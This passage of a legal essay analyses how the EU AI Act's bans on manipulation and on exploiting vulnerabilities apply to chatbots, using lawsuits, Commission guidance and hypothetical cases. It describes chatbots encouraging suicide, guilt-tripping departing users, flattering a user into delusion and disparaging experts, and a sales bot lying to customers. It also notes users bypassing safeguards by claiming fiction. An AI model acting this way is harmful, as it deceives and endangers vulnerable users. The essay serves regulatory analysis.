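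Several critics think the ban misses much of the manipulation likely to come from chatbots. Krook argues that chatbots can harm people through "seemingly insignificant conversations", none of which would attract a regulator's attention. Li and colleagues think EU regulation in general handles subtle distortions, such as reinforced biases, poorly. They count sycophancy as a form of hallucination and object to the focus on factual accuracy, since a flattering answer can mislead without containing a checkable error.

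The experiments described earlier support the critics. The companion chatbots' guilt trips and the shopping chatbot's hidden promotion of sponsored books look like manipulation, but losing a minute or ending up with an unwanted book is far from significant harm.

The Commission argues for a narrow reading partly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If every manipulative sentence could lead to such a fine, providers might make their chatbots cold and evasive, including with users who benefit from some warmth. Lesser manipulation also remains subject to other laws, such as EU consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm.

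A good reason for a high threshold is that "manipulative" and "autonomy" are vague terms, and requiring serious harm keeps regulators from policing ordinary conversation. The fines are a weaker reason, since they are maximum amounts and an authority can impose less for a minor breach. But a high threshold leaves some manipulation that neither the ban nor consumer law covers, as when a political group secretly uses a chatbot to mislead voters. Nobody yet knows how authorities will apply the threshold. A year after the ban took effect, none had announced any enforcement action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

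### Three deaths

Three deaths dominate the debate about harm from chatbots, but none could lead to a case under the ban, because two happened before February 2025 and the third happened in California.

The first case is the suicide of a Belgian man in 2023, which his widow blames on the chatbot Eliza. Krook, citing the newspaper *La Libre*, writes that Eliza ran on the open-source model GPT-J and encouraged the man to kill himself and meet it in heaven. The death is undisputed, but the public account of its cause rests on the widow's testimony and press reports. As of late 2026, no court is known to have tested that account.

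In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who took his own life in February 2024. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, according to the newspaper Dawn. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle this and other families' suits. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, so the settlement left open whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April.

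The third case is still open. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his plans and gave him detailed instructions in his final hours, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from lawyers on the family's side.

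OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. In its answer, summarised in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Raine told the chatbot he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

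In February 2026 the San Francisco court ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI be coordinated (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Raine's suit is one of the twelve. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more in the same court in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old, and state attorneys general have brought their own cases. On 1 December 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026).

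### The Raine case as a causal chain

If Adam Raine had lived in the EU, an authority would have had to establish the following:

1. *The technique.* Encouragement that played on his despair could be manipulative. Instructions are harder to classify, because dangerous information is not necessarily manipulative or deceptive.
2. *From the technique to his decision.* The encouragement must have appreciably impaired his ability to decide and led him to a decision he would not otherwise have taken. **This is the weakest link.**
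3. *From his decision to the harm.* This link is beyond dispute, and no harm is more severe or less reversible.

OpenAI's account of his earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant to the second link because it suggests that he might have made the same decision without ChatGPT, but it does not prove that he would have. A person can have such thoughts for years and act on them only after encouragement, and someone already at risk may be the easiest to influence.

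Raine's earlier thoughts also do not fit the Commission's exception for outside factors very well. The exception covers circumstances that the provider does not know about and that lie outside the person's interactions with the system. By OpenAI's own account, Raine described his history to the chatbot.

The referrals to crisis resources are evidence of precautions, and they make it harder to argue that the chatbot consistently steered him towards suicide. But a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next, so an authority would have to read the conversations in order, paying particular attention to how the chatbot replied when he hesitated or considered telling somebody.

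Even with the full record, an authority might not be able to tell what he would have done otherwise. But likely harm is enough under the ban, so the authority could try to show that replies of this kind raise the risk among vulnerable users in general, without proving what caused this death. A randomised trial in which a chatbot encourages suicidal people to harm themselves would be unethical. The authority might instead compare similar users before and after a change to the model, to see whether they sought help or went on to harm themselves. The provider has the conversations, but much of the evidence about what happened afterwards would have to come from hospitals and families.

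## Exploiting age, disability or social and economic situation

Adam Raine was 16, so an authority in the EU could also have relied on the exploitation ban in Article 5(1)(b). Part of its case would have been easier to make, because this ban doesn't require a particular technique or an impaired decision. The authority would still have had to show distortion, harm, and that the chatbot exploited a vulnerability due to his age. The legal commentary *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act* likewise treats minors as the vulnerable group in the Character.AI case.

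### What counts as exploiting

The European Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use of" a cognitive, emotional, physical or other vulnerability in a way that harms the vulnerable person or somebody else. The word "objectively" suggests that exploitation need not be intentional. But the system must still make use of the vulnerability, so a bad outcome for a vulnerable person is not enough. For example, an app does not exploit blind people's disability merely because they cannot operate it.

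The Commission's example of an AI-powered toy shows why the ban does not require a covert or deceptive technique. The toy encourages children to climb furniture, explore high shelves and handle sharp objects, and it gives them digital rewards and praise as the challenges become riskier. Nothing is hidden or false, since the child knows what to do to earn a reward and receives it as promised. An adult would weigh the reward against the risk of injury, but a small child is curious, likes rewards and does not think far ahead.

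In another example, a game analyses how each child plays and gives personalised rewards at unpredictable moments. Not knowing which attempt will earn a reward gives the child a reason to keep trying, like a gambler at a slot machine. The Commission lists lost sleep, poor concentration, worse school results and social difficulties among the possible consequences. A companion chatbot could work the same way if it were affectionate only now and then. The Commission also describes a human-like system whose simulated emotions make children unhealthily attached to it and lead them to spend more time with it.

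The third example is a chatbot that offers mental health support to people with mental disabilities and exploits their "limited intellectual capacities" to sell them expensive medical products. Even an accurate, clearly labelled sales pitch could breach the ban if it relied on the customer's inability to judge whether she needed the product and the cost caused her significant harm.

Companies are still allowed to try to keep young users interested. The Commission contrasts "deliberate addictive and exploitative design features" with engagement that respects children's autonomy and safety. The word "deliberate" is unfortunate because the Commission says elsewhere that the exploitation ban does not require intent.

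The person whose behaviour changes must be the vulnerable one. The Guidelines mention systems that generate child sexual abuse material as an example of harm to children. But the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the prohibitions, concluded that neither manipulation ban covers these systems, because they do not manipulate the children into doing anything. The report's interpretation fits the statute better, and in July 2026 the legislators added a separate ban for such systems. A chatbot that grooms a child would differ, because it acts on the child's own behaviour.

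### A closed list

The article refers to "any" vulnerabilities but limits them to those due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, read this list as apparently exhaustive, and the Commission agrees. The drafting history supports this reading. Parliament's 2023 version, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* quotes, introduced its list with "including" and covered "known or predicted personality traits", but the final text omits both.

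The table applies the three grounds to some typical cases. The doubtful cases under age and disability are hypothetical.

| Ground | Covered | Doubtful | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Everyone under 18; older people whose judgement or digital skills have declined | A sharp 75-year-old who uses chatbots every day | A naive 25-year-old |
| Disability | Long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments | A first psychotic episode | A few weeks of low mood |
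| Social or economic situation | Extreme poverty; belonging to an ethnic or religious minority | Temporary unemployment, heavy debt or migration status, which the Commission says "may" count | Loneliness; broad consumer traits, such as the model of phone somebody owns |

The words "due to" also require the vulnerability to result from a listed characteristic. If a chatbot flatters a wheelchair user into a bad investment, the exploitation ban does not apply, because his disability is not why the flattery worked. The list leaves out most of the vulnerable users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, whom the researchers made gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Parliament's wording would have covered personality traits such as gullibility.

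### Loneliness, grief and infatuation

The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. In its view, a "specific" social or economic situation means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. The manipulation ban may still apply to a chatbot that exploits lonely people, but the authority must then prove both a prohibited technique and an impaired decision.

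This exclusion matters for companion chatbots. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social involvement with AI. Such attachment does not place an adult in a listed group. But loneliness counts indirectly when the person already belongs to one. The Commission notes that isolation can make manipulation more effective against older people, and a lonely 15-year-old qualifies by age alone.

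The Guidelines do not mention grief, but the same reasoning would exclude it. A lawyer might reply that widowhood is a legal status. That argument would be more convincing if the widow had also lost the household's income, since she would then be in a difficult economic situation too.

Infatuation with the chatbot itself is harder to fit within the ban, because the product has helped to create the weakness. Galli and Novelli would include such cases by treating the interaction between a person and an AI system as a "specific social situation". They draw on sociology and social psychology, where a social situation is an encounter with its own roles, rules and goals. A chatbot may take the role of adviser or companion, and the user may become a learner or a dependant. Whether that makes the user vulnerable would depend on the system's purpose, its setting and how human it seems.

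Galli and Novelli read the statute too broadly, although their description of how people become attached to chatbots is persuasive. Every user interacts with the system, so on their reading the word "specific" would exclude very little, and authorities could use the exploitation ban to avoid the extra conditions of the manipulation ban. Recital 29's examples, extreme poverty and minority status, also describe a person's place in society, not their relationship with a product. Galli and Novelli wrote before the Commission published its narrower interpretation, which a court would probably prefer.

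### When a mental illness is a disability

Recital 29 uses the definition of disability in an EU directive on accessibility, which covers people with "long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments" that, together with various barriers, may hinder their full participation in society on an equal basis with others. The definition does not mention a diagnosis, so somebody whose depression has kept her out of work for years probably meets it even if she has never seen a doctor. Because the impairment must be long-term, a diagnosed illness that passes in a month probably does not qualify.

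This ban is difficult to apply when an impairment has only just appeared. When a student has his first psychotic episode, nobody may know whether the impairment will last. If an authority has to wait to find out, the ban will give him little protection while he is most suggestible. The same problem arises when a person with no history of illness has a sudden suicidal crisis. The authority could rely on the separate ban on manipulation instead, or argue that "long-term" includes conditions that are likely to persist.

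The Commission's therapy example doesn't help much here because it treats "mental disabilities" as limited intellect. Most people with depression or bipolar disorder understand a price list. A chatbot would be more likely to exploit their hopelessness, need for reassurance or, during a manic phase, overconfidence. The Commission's general definition includes emotional vulnerabilities like these.

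In its 2026 review, the European Commission wrote that the most harmful self-help chatbots may fall under both bans, but it did not explain how harmful a chatbot would have to be. It promised to monitor these chatbots and AI companions. Most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need to amend the prohibitions yet, mainly because they had little experience with them.

### Vulnerabilities that a chatbot infers

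Few users tell a chatbot that they are poor, disabled or young, but it can often infer this from questions about overdue rent, the side effects of a medicine or tomorrow's maths test. Galli and Novelli point out that Article 5 does not settle whether the system must have and use information about the vulnerability, or whether a harmful result is enough. They contrast an advertising system that detects a user's money troubles and bombards her with payday loan offers with a system that recommends expensive treatments to everyone, including people who cannot afford them, without using information about their finances.

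According to the European Commission, a chatbot can exploit users' vulnerabilities without being told about them. One of its examples is a chatbot that was not built for migrants but has many users, "some of whom happen to be migrants". The chatbot identifies and exploits these users' vulnerabilities and discontent, pushing them towards violent extremism. The example does not depend on anyone having declared their migrant status.

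Responding to a vulnerability is different, though, from being able to infer it. Suppose a 14-year-old mentions her school timetable and the chatbot answers exactly as it would answer an adult. It has missed a clue, which may be careless, but it has not yet used her age. It has used her age if the mention of school makes its replies more clingy. The paired test described earlier, with users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem, could reveal such a change.

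### One design for everyone

A company might therefore argue that a chatbot that treats all users alike cannot exploit anyone. The Commission partly accepts this, saying that a system with an unintended bias against disadvantaged people should not "automatically" count as exploiting them, because it does not target them. That protection ends if the company knows of an unlawful and harmful bias and does not correct it.

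The argument is weak for a product aimed at a vulnerable group, since the toy could set every child the same challenges and still exploit children. For a general product, equal treatment can hide how much the design depends on vulnerable users. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 5% of them minors, and sends everyone the same plea to stay when they say goodnight. If the plea keeps 1% of the adults and 20% of the minors up past midnight, it affects 9,500 adults and 10,000 minors, so more than half of those affected are minors.

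At launch, the company could say that it had not targeted children. That defence is much less convincing once the company has seen such figures and kept the plea because it raises usage. The Commission's rule about known effects concerns unlawful discrimination against people in a specific social or economic situation, but the same reasoning should apply to age and disability.

Whether a chatbot treats all users alike also affects which ban applies. The Commission wants authorities to look at the dominant aspect of the practice. If the practice works regardless of particular vulnerabilities, the manipulation ban takes precedence, and authorities consider the effects on vulnerable people under that ban. If it targets a listed group or aims to exploit the group's weaknesses, the exploitation ban applies instead. Guilt-tripping every user would thus fall under the manipulation ban, but the exploitation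 ban would apply if the chatbot did this only to teenagers.

The statute does not make the two bans mutually exclusive, and a practice can meet the conditions of both. Under the Commission's rule, a provider could benefit from showing that its chatbot pressured adults too, because the case could then fall under the manipulation ban, where the authority has more to prove. A court could avoid that result by letting the authority rely on both bans.

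### What the usage figures show

Providers can hardly claim not to know that children use their chatbots. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of the 9-year-olds, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). If the sample was spread evenly across the ages, it included only about 135 nine-year-olds, so the figure for that age could be off by about eight percentage points. Even at the low end of that range, about a quarter of them would have used one.

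*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026), an article for the American broadcaster NPR, reports that nearly three-quarters of young people had used chatbots by age 13, and that most say they turn to them for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. A provider should therefore expect conversations with distressed children, whatever age limit its terms of use set.

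Older teenagers also use AI for company. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. These figures combine minors with young adults, whom the age ground does not cover.

Neither survey shows that chatbots harm the young people who use them. A child counted as a user may have asked a chatbot only one question. In the Gallup study, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to seek one out. Most of these users also had at least one strong in-person friendship. About 93% of all respondents did, and even if the remaining 7% all used AI companions, they would make up only about a fifth (7/33) of companion users.

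*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the difference was still there two weeks after people had gone back to AI. The study was not about minors, and 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. Their answers suggest that, without a chatbot, they asked other people for help and paid more attention to them. So a chatbot may make people lonelier just by being useful, without exploiting anyone.

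## Whether the ban reaches general-purpose chatbots

The participants in that experiment used a general-purpose chatbot, mostly for productivity. Other people use the same product as a friend, a therapist or a financial adviser, whatever its provider intended. An authority can look for signs of manipulation in a sales bot or a companion app by comparing its behaviour with its stated purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose to compare against. Some lawyers conclude that the manipulation ban covers general-purpose chatbots like any other product, while sceptics expect it to apply to them very rarely.

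### The case for coverage

The argument for coverage is that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are AI systems, Article 5 contains no exemption for general use, and a technique need only have the effect of distorting behaviour, whatever the provider intended. The European Commission accepts this conclusion in paragraph 39 of the Guidelines, which applies the prohibitions to every AI system, whether it has an intended purpose or a general one. Its help desk for the Act says the same of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and adds that their developers may need to build in safeguards against manipulation.

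artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, an analysis on a website that the Future of Life Institute runs, makes the argument from the wording of the exploitation ban. The sentence refers to "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour and does not mention an intended purpose or use. It can therefore apply to a general-purpose chatbot that people use for therapy as well as to an app that a company markets for therapy. The manipulation ban contains the same phrase, so the argument carries over.

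Whether therapy software is a medical device, and so possibly a high-risk AI system, depends on whether its maker intends it for a specific medical purpose. A provider can often avoid those rules by making no medical claims, but this does not help it avoid the prohibitions in Article 5.

Two definitions complicate the argument. The Act defines *putting into service* as supplying a system "for its intended purpose", so intended purpose does matter for one of the three acts that can breach the ban. This hardly matters for a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, because its provider has also placed it on the market. But *placing on the market* means making a system available for the first time, and providers keep changing their chatbots after that. If an update makes a previously harmless chatbot manipulative, its provider could argue that the product it placed on the market was lawful.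 The Commission answers in paragraph 20 that compliance is a continuous duty, which includes monitoring and updating the system. A court could reach the same result by treating a major update as a new system, or by holding that a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers also uses it.

The argument also relies too heavily on the word "effect", which describes the distortion and not the technique. It therefore shows that a general-purpose chatbot can breach the ban, but not that any particular one does.

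### Why it might seldom apply

Those who doubt that the ban reaches general-purpose chatbots argue that nobody designed the chatbot to manipulate, its users determine what it writes, its provider has built in safeguards, and few conversations cause significant harm. Krook relies mainly on the difficulty of proving purpose, causation and harm.

General-purpose chatbots are usually not designed to manipulate people, but they can still do so. Krook recalls that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, and encouraged him to leave his wife, although Bing was a search engine and this was not part of its purpose. On the Commission's reading, manipulative behaviour that a system learned in training can count as purposeful, but incidental manipulation does not. The argument that a chatbot was not designed to manipulate is therefore strongest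 when the behaviour is rare and unrepeated.

The claim about users is stronger. Krook considers whether the intent lies with the user, and compares the chatbot to a hammer, which the hardware store does not sell as a weapon. If a man asks for the best case for resigning and gets it, the chatbot has done what he asked. But unlike a hammer, a chatbot can respond when its user hesitates. Jaswant Singh Chail's plan to kill the Queen was his own, but the chatbot encouraged him when he expressed doubts. The Guidelines also count replies to users' questions. In their example, a chatbot pushes migrants towards extremism "in response to their queries". An authority should therefore ask what the chatbot added to the request, such as false certainty, pressure or a reason to ignore other people.

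Safeguards reduce the number of harmful conversations only if they address the right problem. Telling users they are talking to a machine will not stop it from flattering them. Krook cites an experiment in which some people mistook a chatbot for a human even though it had identified itself as a machine, and mentions growing evidence that such labels can increase users' trust. A filter that checks each message separately can also miss a conversation that becomes harmful gradually.

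The harm threshold excludes nearly all conversations, but not necessarily the product, because with so many users even a tiny failure rate leads to some serious harm. The harmful conversations look like evidence of a technique rather than a series of accidents if they have enough in common, for example if they all involve users with delusions and the same kind of flattering reply.

The large number of people who use general-purpose chatbots creates another difficulty for authorities. The statute prohibits placing on the market "an AI system that deploys" a banned technique, which read literally covers the whole product. Withdrawing a chatbot that millions of people use for homework and office work would harm the public far more than withdrawing a dishonest sales bot. The Commission's emphasis on monitoring and updates suggests that a provider could end a breach by correcting the chatbot's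 behaviour. If a court thought withdrawal was the only remedy, it would probably be more reluctant to find a breach.

### What the Commission expects of providers

Paragraph 40 of the Guidelines says that providers must not release systems, general-purpose ones included, that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. The Commission derives this from the words "placing on the market" and "putting into service". It then sets out what it expects:

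- Providers should build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards against harmful behaviour and misuse.
- Their contracts with deployers should exclude prohibited uses.
- Their instructions should give deployers appropriate information, including about the human oversight that the system needs.
- Deployers, for their part, should not bypass the safeguards.

The Commission gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative and deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm. Its provider should take measures before release, such as safe and ethical design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use and user controls.

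These expectations apply only where the harmful behaviour or misuse is reasonably foreseeable and the measures are feasible and proportionate for the system in question. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #24* (2025), a law firm's commentary, describes the expectations as particularly challenging for general-purpose providers, who may not see how deployers use their systems, but says these limits offer some comfort.

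Paragraph 41 sets a lighter standard for providers where a ban depends on a very specific purpose or setting. For example, Article 5 prohibits inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The provider of a system that can infer emotions may not know whether a customer uses it in an office, so it can rely mainly on its terms and instructions, and act if it learns of misuse. But a footnote limits this category to points (d) to (h) of the article, which excludes the two manipulation bans. The exclusion makes sense because a manipulative reply is usually visible in the conversation itself, whatever the setting. A chatbot provider that only forbade manipulation in its terms of use would fall well short of what the Commission expects.

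Whether a safeguard is proportionate depends on its side effects as well as its cost. Suppose the user seems delusional in 1,000 out of a million conversations, and a detector finds 900 of these but also flags 2% of the other 999,000, or 19,980. Only about 4% of the 20,880 flagged conversations are real cases. Cutting off every flagged user would therefore mostly penalize people who aren't delusional, such as novelists, philosophers and people with unusual hobbies. Having the chatbot check its claims more carefully and stop praising the user would do those people little harm, so a provider could hardly call these measures disproportionate.

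A provider does not breach Article 5 merely by ignoring these expectations, because the article contains no separate duty to install safeguards and an authority must still prove every condition of the ban. The expectations show what the Commission will treat as a reasonable precaution. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, they also bind the Commission when it applies the law, unless it can justify departing from them.

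### The model maker, the persona builder and the user

Several companies may share responsibility for one conversation. In a hypothetical case, a start-up sells a companion persona called Mara. It rents access to a large developer's model and writes the instructions that set Mara's personality and make it remember past conversations and message users at night.

The start-up is Mara's provider, even though it never trained a model. If it instructs Mara to make users feel guilty about leaving, it cannot blame the model's developer, even if the model is very good at doing so.

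A developer that supplies only a model is outside Article 5. But developers often supply filters and tools around the model as well, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI system includes systems meant for integration into others. A developer that supplies such a system is a provider too, and the expectations in paragraph 40 apply to it. It is unclear exactly when a model with a few filters becomes a system.

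Paragraph 20 of the Guidelines divides responsibility according to who is best placed to prevent the harm. The developer can change what its training rewards, so it is best placed to correct a model that endorses false beliefs whatever persona it plays. The start-up decides how its companion, Mara, behaves and what messages she sends at midnight. In a harder case, the model is slightly too agreeable and the start-up has told Mara always to take the user's side. Either might be harmless alone, but together they produce a companion that never disagrees. The start-up should probably bear most of the responsibility, because only it can test the finished product.

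The start-up can test properly only if it knows what to look for. For high-risk systems, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets out what an original provider must give a company that takes over its role, including information about "known limitations and failure modes" and access for testing. No such rule covers a companion persona that is not high-risk, so the start-up has to rely on its contract and on the Commission's non-binding call for appropriate information.

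This gap disappears when one company builds both the model and the chatbot. Krook describes the celebrity chatbots that Meta launched in 2023, which had the faces and personalities of celebrities and ran on Meta's own Llama 2 model. Meta could test the model and the personalities together, and it spent "thousands of hours" testing the chatbots before release.

Users can also cause manipulation on purpose. A man who asks a chatbot to shame him into going to the gym has chosen the pressure himself, and the Commission treats free and informed consent as a sign of lawful persuasion. His consent does not cover messages he requests to frighten his girlfriend into staying with him. He is acting in a personal capacity, so he is not a deployer unless what he does is a crime. It is also doubtful whether the AI system "deploys" a technique when it only drafts the messages and he sends them. Paragraph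 72 suggests that it can, since the Commission includes people who encounter deceptive AI-generated content without talking to the system. The provider may then be responsible if it could foresee such requests and its chatbot readily fulfils them.

A provider is in a stronger legal position if a user has to work hard to get around its safeguards. The Guidelines do not specify how much effort makes misuse unforeseeable, but the legislators came closer to answering this when they banned sexual deepfakes.

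### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. Its first part, Article 5(1)(ba), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Its second part, Article 5(1)(bb), covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Violating either part carries the Act's highest fines, as does violating the manipulation ban.

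On their own, these two provisions would be very broad, because many image generators could produce such a picture if somebody tried long enough. The legislators therefore added Article 5(1a), which *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) divides into conditions for providers and a condition for deployers.

A provider breaches the ban if producing the material is the system's intended purpose, as with an app that "undresses" people in photographs. A provider also breaches it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the provider designed or trained the system, people can obtain the material without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second test extends the ban to general-purpose systems. A deployer breaches the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

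Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This is slightly more lenient than the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report, and take account of foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system, since a company that runs a service on its own website can do more than one that has published a model for anyone to download.

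The Commission has opened a consultation on draft guidelines for the ban. The consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Does the new rule narrow or widen the manipulation ban?

Article 5(1a) expressly applies only to the two new provisions. The manipulation ban has no equivalent, as this comparison shows:

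| Question | Deepfake ban | Manipulation ban |
|---|---|---|
| When does it cover the provider of a general-purpose system? | When the output is foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards are inadequate | The statute has no special rule; the Commission expects feasible and proportionate safeguards |
| When does it cover a deployer? | Only when the deployer acts for the purpose of making the material | When the use has the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour |
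| Must an authority prove harm? | No | Yes, significant harm or its reasonable likelihood |
| What does consent change? | Explicit consent lifts the ban on intimate material, but not on child abuse material | The statute is silent; the Commission treats informed consent as a sign of lawful persuasion |

Providers can argue that the contrast narrows the manipulation ban. In 2026 the legislators wrote a detailed rule to cover general-purpose systems with poor safeguards. If Article 5 already covered such systems whenever they produced a forbidden result, much of that rule would seem unnecessary. On this view, the manipulation ban covers a general-purpose chatbot only if someone designed it to manipulate. Providers could add that Recital 14 justifies the new ban's interference with free expression and business partly because the ban requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures from providers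 whose systems serve other purposes. A manipulation ban without that limit might interfere too much.

The same silence can also be used to argue the opposite. The legislators knew how to protect providers with good safeguards and deployers with innocent purposes, but did not do so in the manipulation ban. On this reading, a provider could breach the ban however good its safeguards are, and a deployer could breach it without meaning to. If a bank puts a supplier's chatbot on its website and the chatbot deceives customers into taking ruinous loans, the bank would have a defence under a rule like Article 5(1a), but the text of Article 5(1)(a) gives it none.

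The recitals support neither argument strongly. Recitals 10 to 16 explain the deepfake ban and do not mention the manipulation bans. Recital 11 lists clarity for providers and deployers as one reason for the amendment, and Recital 12 explains the need to define the scope of "the prohibition", meaning the deepfake ban. A 2026 regulation is also weak evidence of what the legislators meant by words they adopted in 2024.

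The narrowing argument is the weaker of the two because it doesn't account for why the deepfake ban needed a limit. Producing the material is enough to breach that ban, without any proof of harm. The manipulation ban is already limited, because an authority must prove a technique, an impaired and altered decision, and significant harm. The legislators could leave out a rule on safeguards without making the ban unlimited, so the omission is no reason to read in a requirement that somebody designed the chatbot to manipulate.

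The widening argument is right about the text, especially for deployers, but its practical effect is probably small. The Commission already considers whether a provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm and took suitable precautions. A court that cares about proportionality would likely do the same. In the bank's case, the outcome would then depend on whether it had tested the chatbot and responded to complaints.

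Article 5(1a) does not apply to manipulation, but authorities may borrow its treatment of circumvention as a sensible way to judge which misuse is foreseeable. A provider should expect users to get past a chatbot's safeguards by saying that the conversation is fiction, because doing so requires no modification. Downloading a model and retraining it to remove the safeguards, however, is a significant technical modification.

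The idea of a reproducible outcome is harder to apply to manipulation. A tester can request a sexual deepfake and look at the picture. A manipulative conversation may take weeks and never run the same way twice, so an authority would have to look for a stable rate instead of an identical result. If a chatbot endorses a delusion in 0.5% of long test conversations, 100 tests have only a 39% chance of revealing the problem at least once (1 − 0.995^100), so a provider that finds nothing in 100 tests has not shown that its chatbot is safe. With 1,000 tests, the chance of detection is over 99%.

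### Three systems compared

The following hypothetical systems show how the type of product affects the result.

A company that installs solar panels runs a sales bot that it trained to get signed contracts. The bot has learned to tell customers, falsely, that a government subsidy ends at midnight. Many customers take out €20,000 loans that evening.

A companion chatbot for adults reproaches users when they say goodbye, because its provider's training rewarded long conversations. Most users stay a few minutes longer. Over several months, some give up their friends and miss so much work that they lose their jobs.

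A man tells a general-purpose chatbot that he has invented a machine that produces free energy. At first it lists objections. After six weeks it calls him a pioneer. When he asks whether to consult a physicist before quitting his job, it tells him physicists are too narrow-minded to understand him. He quits and spends his savings of €60,000 on a workshop. The provider had trained the chatbot on user ratings and tested it only in short conversations.

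| Element | Sales bot | Companion chatbot | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banned technique | Yes, deceptive | Yes, manipulative | Doubtful: flattery and false assurances, but perhaps only an error |
| "Purposefully", for manipulative techniques | Not needed for deception | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Doubtful: depends on whether the behaviour is a pattern |
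| Ability to decide appreciably impaired | Yes | Doubtful: users can see the pressure | Probably, since the replies removed his doubts |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Probably, if an honest version sells less | Yes for staying longer; doubtful for giving up friends | Doubtful: he might have resigned anyway |
| Significant harm, caused or likely | Yes for households that cannot afford the loan; doubtful for the rest | No for lost minutes; yes for lost jobs | Yes |
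| Harm foreseeable and precautions lacking | Yes | Yes | Probably: sycophancy was a known risk |
| Likely result | Breach, if enough loans are ruinous | No breach for most users; possible breach for the isolated group | Open |

The sales bot is the easiest case because one lie links the technique to the contract. The company might reply that customers received working panels at a fair price. That defence would help with customers who can afford the repayments and might have bought panels the following month, but not with a pensioner who has to sell her house.

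For most users of the companion chatbot, the final condition, harm, is not met. For the users who lost their jobs, the harm is serious enough, but the authority has to connect it to the reproaches. People who were already withdrawing from friends may have spent more time with the app anyway. A randomised trial that switched off the reproaches for some users could separate the two explanations if it ran long enough to measure missed work and lost friendships as well as time on the app. If the users were 15 instead of 30, the authority could turn to the exploitation ban.

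With the general-purpose chatbot, the difficulties come earlier in the analysis. Nobody can seriously dispute the harm, but the provider can say that its chatbot made an honest mistake about physics in an unusual conversation. The remark about physicists is the best evidence against that. A wrong statement about energy might be a hallucination, but discouraging a man from checking it with an expert appeals to his pride and keeps him from being corrected. The authority would look for similar remarks in other users' conversations. If it found that the chatbot regularly turned people against those who doubted them, the behaviour would no longer look incidental.

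The authority would then have to show that the man would not otherwise have resigned. His question about the physicist helps, because it shows he was still undecided. If he had resigned before he first opened the chatbot, the case about his job would fail, though the authority could still ask whether the chatbot persuaded him to spend his savings.

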